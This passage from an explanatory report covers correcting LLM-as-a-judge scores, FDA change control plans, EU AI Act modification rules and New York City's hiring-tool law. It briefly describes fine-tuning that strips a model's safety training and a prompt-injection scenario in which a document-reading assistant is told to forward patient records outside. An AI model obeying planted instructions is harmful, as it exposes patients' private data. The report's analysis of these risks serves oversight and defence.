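The correction is small here, but it is larger for models with very low or very high accuracy. This judge would score a model with 30% correct answers at 41%, and one with 90% correct answers at 83%. The real difference of 60 points between them would appear as 42 points.

The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on the experts' sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the margin of error. If experts had marked 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the true rate in this example would probably be between 50% and 64%, however many answers the judge had marked. The range is much wider with a poor judge. If a judge passes 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, the last step divides by the difference, 0.10, which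 turns a one-point error into a ten-point error.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the sample and on everything else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption after using 164 checked pairs of review comments to correct a judge's results on 65,704. Self-preference would make this assumption false. If the judge passed 40% of its own model's wrong answers instead of 20%, the same 60% score would mean only (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 40%, were correct. Experts should therefore mark a sample from each model in the comparison.

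If a judge reports no failures at all, no formula can correct its result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in AI agents that handled transactions. Without human marking, a failure rate of zero from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate.

### When a short spot check is enough

A short check is enough when people can mark the answers reliably and the decision doesn't depend on a small difference in scores. Suppose a text-matching grader gives one model 85% on a multiple-choice test and another 60%. For each model, staff read 100 answers that the grader passed and 100 that it rejected, and find no grading mistakes. By the 3/r formula, the grader is probably wrong on fewer than 3% of each group, and errors that rare can't explain a gap of 25 points. If the scores were 85% and 84%, the same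 check wouldn't be enough, because errors below 3% could still explain the gap.

Staff should sample passed and rejected answers separately, because a random sample of a strong model's answers contains few rejected ones. They should check the strongest model's rejected answers most closely, since those are the most likely to have been rejected by mistake.

*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, used a check of about this size for a model judge. Two reviewers produced 200 pairs of marks. Their kappa was 0.82 with each other, and 0.69 and 0.64 with the judge. Most of the judge's errors were passing answers that the reviewers would have failed. This level of agreement is probably good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to report an exact score. It would also be too low for a test that decides whether a model needs safeguards against weapons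 misuse, where one wrongly rejected answer could matter.

### When the answers are too hard to check

Human marking can validate a grader only if the humans are right. Suppose half of the answers to very hard questions are correct, and experts mark 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones accurately. A perfect judge would agree with the experts only 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.6. A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would have a kappa of 1, so someone choosing by kappa would pick the worse judge.

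Experts struggle to judge even ordinary code. In METR's experiment, maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already adopted. Three engineers screened each task in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI later found flaws that they had not removed.

AI can help with checking, but it doesn't yet replace people. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, AI agents working with a researcher who made the final decisions found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249. The engineers did better especially at noticing tests that were too weak. But people often miss errors even with the evidence in front of them, and they may miss more if they let the AI decide where to look.

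Another approach is to create test cases with known answers, so the evaluator doesn't have to be a better scientist than the judge. *Tampered ML* (2026) plants flaws in the designs of machine-learning studies and asks judges to pick the original. Judges often picked the original when the two versions were shown in one order but not in the other, so order still affected their choices on this harder material. The method's weakness is that a judge may find planted flaws more easily than the ones researchers make by accident.

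For some mathematics, a program can check every step of a formal proof, and a person only has to confirm that the proof establishes the intended statement. Most medical and scientific answers can't be checked this way. If evaluators can't find a reliable way to validate an automated grader there, they can still publish the share of answers it passed, but they should name the grader and not call the result accuracy.

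## Reclassifying a tool when it or its use changes

A grader that marked one model's answers well may do worse when a new model words its answers differently. Classifications go out of date too. An office that exempts a tool from validation is judging it as it is on that day, and four kinds of change can make the judgement wrong:

- **Updates.** The supplier of a record summariser replaces the language model inside it.
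- **New uses.** A lender starts using its credit score to choose employees.
- **Shifts in people or data.** A recession makes all kinds of borrowers more likely to default.
- **New connections.** A dose spreadsheet gains an assistant that can send orders to the pharmacy.

Rules work best for updates and new uses, because somebody decides to make those changes. They work less well for shifts in data, which can happen without anybody touching the tool, and for new connections, which may arrive in a routine update that nobody at the hospital requested.

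### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every three months could need four reviews a year. The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

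The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three things:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells a program that finds wrist fractures in adults' X-rays. The company plans to retrain the program every three months on images from more hospitals, and to release a new version only if it finds at least 90% of the fractures in a set of test images.

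| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The retrained version finds 92% of the fractures | The company can release it without a new submission |
| The retrained version finds 88% | The company can't release it under the plan |
| The company wants to offer the program for children | It needs a new submission, because the plan covers only adults |
| The company wants to lower the pass mark to 85% | It generally needs a new submission, because this changes the plan |

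Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding such cases.

The plan also has to specify a large enough test. With only 200 fracture images, a version that really finds 88% of fractures has more than a one in five chance of scoring 90% or better by luck. With 5,000 images, it has almost no chance. The company could also keep retraining until a version happens to pass, so the plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh images for each.

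Change control plans suit retraining better than they suit a record summariser built on another company's language model. The summariser's maker can promise to run the same tests on every new model, but it can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The FDA would probably find such a plan too vague.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications (Article 43(4)).

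A lender that refits the weights of its credit score every year could therefore describe the refitting in its first assessment and avoid repeating the assessment each time. Adding the applicant's postcode without having planned it could require a new assessment, because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity and the score might no longer meet the Act's requirements on biased data. Using the score to choose employees would change its purpose, even if every weight stayed the same.

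Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The same applies if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, as when a benefits office uses a general summariser to assess claims. This is a good rule because the original developer may know nothing about the new use.

The phrase about affecting compliance is the weak point, because the provider usually decides whether a change affects compliance and saves the cost of a new assessment by deciding that it doesn't. Nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will check these decisions, since the rules for the listed high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027.

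### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Many companies fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on their own data. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if it changes the original significantly. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a change counts as significant only if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

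Take the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose a group of hospitals fine-tunes all the parameters on 10 million clinical notes of 500 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10²¹ operations

This is a thousandth of the threshold. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $2,900. Reaching the threshold would take 5 trillion tokens and about $2.9 million, so hardly any hospital will become a provider by fine-tuning a model.

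If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, it should set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would then fall to 3.3 × 10²². The hospitals would reach it after 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, so they have a reason to find out the real figure.

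Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that a modifier's duties cover only its modification, and that the threshold never applies to the original provider. The Commission considers a model the same model however much its original developer continues to train it. The developer already has a provider's duties, which limits any loophole this creates.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Someone could do the same to a stronger model and stay far below the one-third compute threshold. The threshold sensibly spares hospitals from writing documentation for a model they barely changed, but it shouldn't decide who has to test a modified model for safety.

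### When the data shift

The lender's policy is to refuse applicants whose chance of default is over 8%. Its credit score gives homeowners with a new job and no missed payments a 6.9% chance, so the lender accepts them. If a recession doubles the odds of default, their true risk rises to 12.9%, but the score still shows 6.9% and the lender still accepts them.

None of the rules on modification applies, because nobody has modified anything. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. For the lender, that could mean comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the lender would expect 69 defaults and see about 129, far too large a difference to be chance. But borrowers take months to default, and the lender goes on making bad loans in the meantime. Watching for missed first payments would give it an earlier warning.

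### When a spreadsheet gains an assistant

Suppose the company that makes a hospital's spreadsheet program adds a language model that can read patients' notes, fill in cells and send messages. The phenytoin formula still multiplies weight by 18 and passes all the hospital's earlier tests. A doctor asks the model to order a child's dose. The model finds "weight 44" in a note, enters the number as kilograms when it was in pounds, and sends the pharmacy an order for 792 milligrams. Before the update, a nurse typed in the weight with the child in front of her, so she had a chance to notice a mistake like this.

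A search box can change in the same way. The old one only listed documents that contained certain words, so an instruction planted in a document would have been harmless. If the new one has a model that reads the documents and can send email, someone could plant an instruction to forward patient records to an outside address, and the model might follow it.

Under Colorado's law, a spreadsheet loses its exemption if it uses a language model. Under the AI Act, a plain spreadsheet was probably never an AI system, so the hospital has no earlier assessment to repeat. Somebody has to recognise that it now has an AI system to classify, and the hospital may not notice if the assistant appears overnight as a new button.

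A hospital could set its own rule to reclassify any tool that gains a new source of input or a new ability to take actions. It could also switch the assistant off in spreadsheets that calculate doses, which would take less time than validating it.

### Leaving employers to classify their own tools

Most of these rules leave each company to judge whether they apply to it. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, has been in force since July 2023, long enough to show how this can work in practice. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

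New York City (2021) defines a covered tool as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law excludes calculators, spreadsheets, databases, junk email filters and several other tools, but only if they neither support such decisions nor materially affect people. As in California, the list adds very little to the definition.

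The implementing rule, New York City's *Subchapter T* (2023), narrows the law considerably. A tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The rule also requires that a computer choose at least some of the inputs or their weights, so it leaves out a points table that a manager made up. The research institute Data & Society had objected to this emphasis on technique and, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, asked the city to cover any algorithmic scoring.

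The weighting condition is easy to avoid. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and experience 25%, the tool is covered. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the tool is no longer covered because no criterion outweighs the others. An applicant who gets 90 from the tool and 60 on everything else drops from 72 points to 70.5.

The tool's score may still decide nearly all of the difference between applicants' totals. If interviewers give everyone between 70 and 75 and the tool's scores range from 20 to 95, the interview can move an applicant's total by less than two points, while the tool can move it by 26.

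Vendors also interpret the law for their customers. Hogan Assessments tells employers in *Hogan's Position on NYC Local Law 144* that the law applies only to tools that are the primary factor in a decision. This is a fair summary of the first two conditions, but it omits the case where an employer lets a low score overrule a good interview.

### Searching for 391 employers' audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find evidence that employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

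Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't tell how many of the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, or put the audit where the students didn't look. It might also have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, and the researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

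They also asked the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. In the city's example, the tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. US employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market would fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

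The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently. But published audits were still scarce a year later, when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public one and found 44 reports.

### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said the department was not an expert in AI.

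In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The shortage of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

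The department also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department didn't consistently use the technical help available to it when deciding whether a tool was covered.

The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Those two recommendations were probably the most useful, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved.

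The department has since become tougher in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a bigger budget and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. It is too early to tell whether the tougher approach will bring many cases under Local Law 144.

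### Safeguards against convenient classifications

Four safeguards could make self-classification more honest, though the evidence for most of them is thin.

Requiring written reasons is the least burdensome option. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to explain why its tool isn't covered, whereas the AI Act requires providers to document a claim that their system is exempt under Article 6(3). If New York's employers had to file one page naming the tool and the condition it fails to meet, researchers could distinguish employers with no tool from those claiming an exemption. There is no good evidence yet that having to write reasons makes people classify more accurately, and a lawyer can write a plausible justification for almost any classification.

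*Public registers* let outsiders object, but they list only what people report. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The March 2026 edition had a record number, which is a good sign but doesn't show how many tools are missing. A state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

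*Random audits* have the best evidence, most of it from other fields. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to check pollution from factories in Gujarat, India, paid them from a central fund instead of letting the factories pay them, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so these results can't be attributed to the rechecks alone.

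In New York, inspectors would need to visit employers that say the law doesn't apply to them. The Comptroller rechecked only companies that had already published audits. Suppose 1,000 employers claim to be outside the law, and the city inspects 60 at random and finds six wrong. It could estimate that 10% of all such claims are wrong, with a likely range of about 4% to 20%. Wright and colleagues couldn't calculate this share. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, a year's violation costs $547,500, so a 6% chance of inspection would cost a violator about $33,000 on average. Some employers would still take the risk to avoid publishing evidence that could be used against them in a discrimination lawsuit.

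*Expiry dates* force people to reassess a tool. A bias audit under Local Law 144 lapses after a year, and the new audit should also catch shifts in the applicant pool. But an employer's decision that its tool isn't covered never lapses. Timko and Schmidt report that the department didn't routinely check audit dates, so the law offers little evidence about how well expiry works when enforced.

I would combine written reasons with random audits, because an inspector can check a specific claim much faster than an undocumented one.

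### Tools that never change

One objection to rechecking is that it burdens people whose tools stay the same. An organisation that spent a day each year revalidating each of its 5,000 spreadsheets would need about 20 full-time staff, mostly to confirm that nothing had changed.

To reclassify a tool, someone only has to check whether the software, its use, the people it is used on or its connections have changed, not validate it again. For about 5,000 spreadsheets, at five minutes each, that takes about 420 hours a year. A program can compare each file with last year's copy. If it finds changes in 500 of them, staff can check those every year and the rest every three years, which reduces the work to about 170 hours a year.

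Comparing files won't catch changes made outside them. If the ward replaced its kilogram scales with ones that read in pounds, the phenytoin spreadsheet would still match last year's copy. The hospital would do better to ask on the order form for new scales which spreadsheets use the weights.
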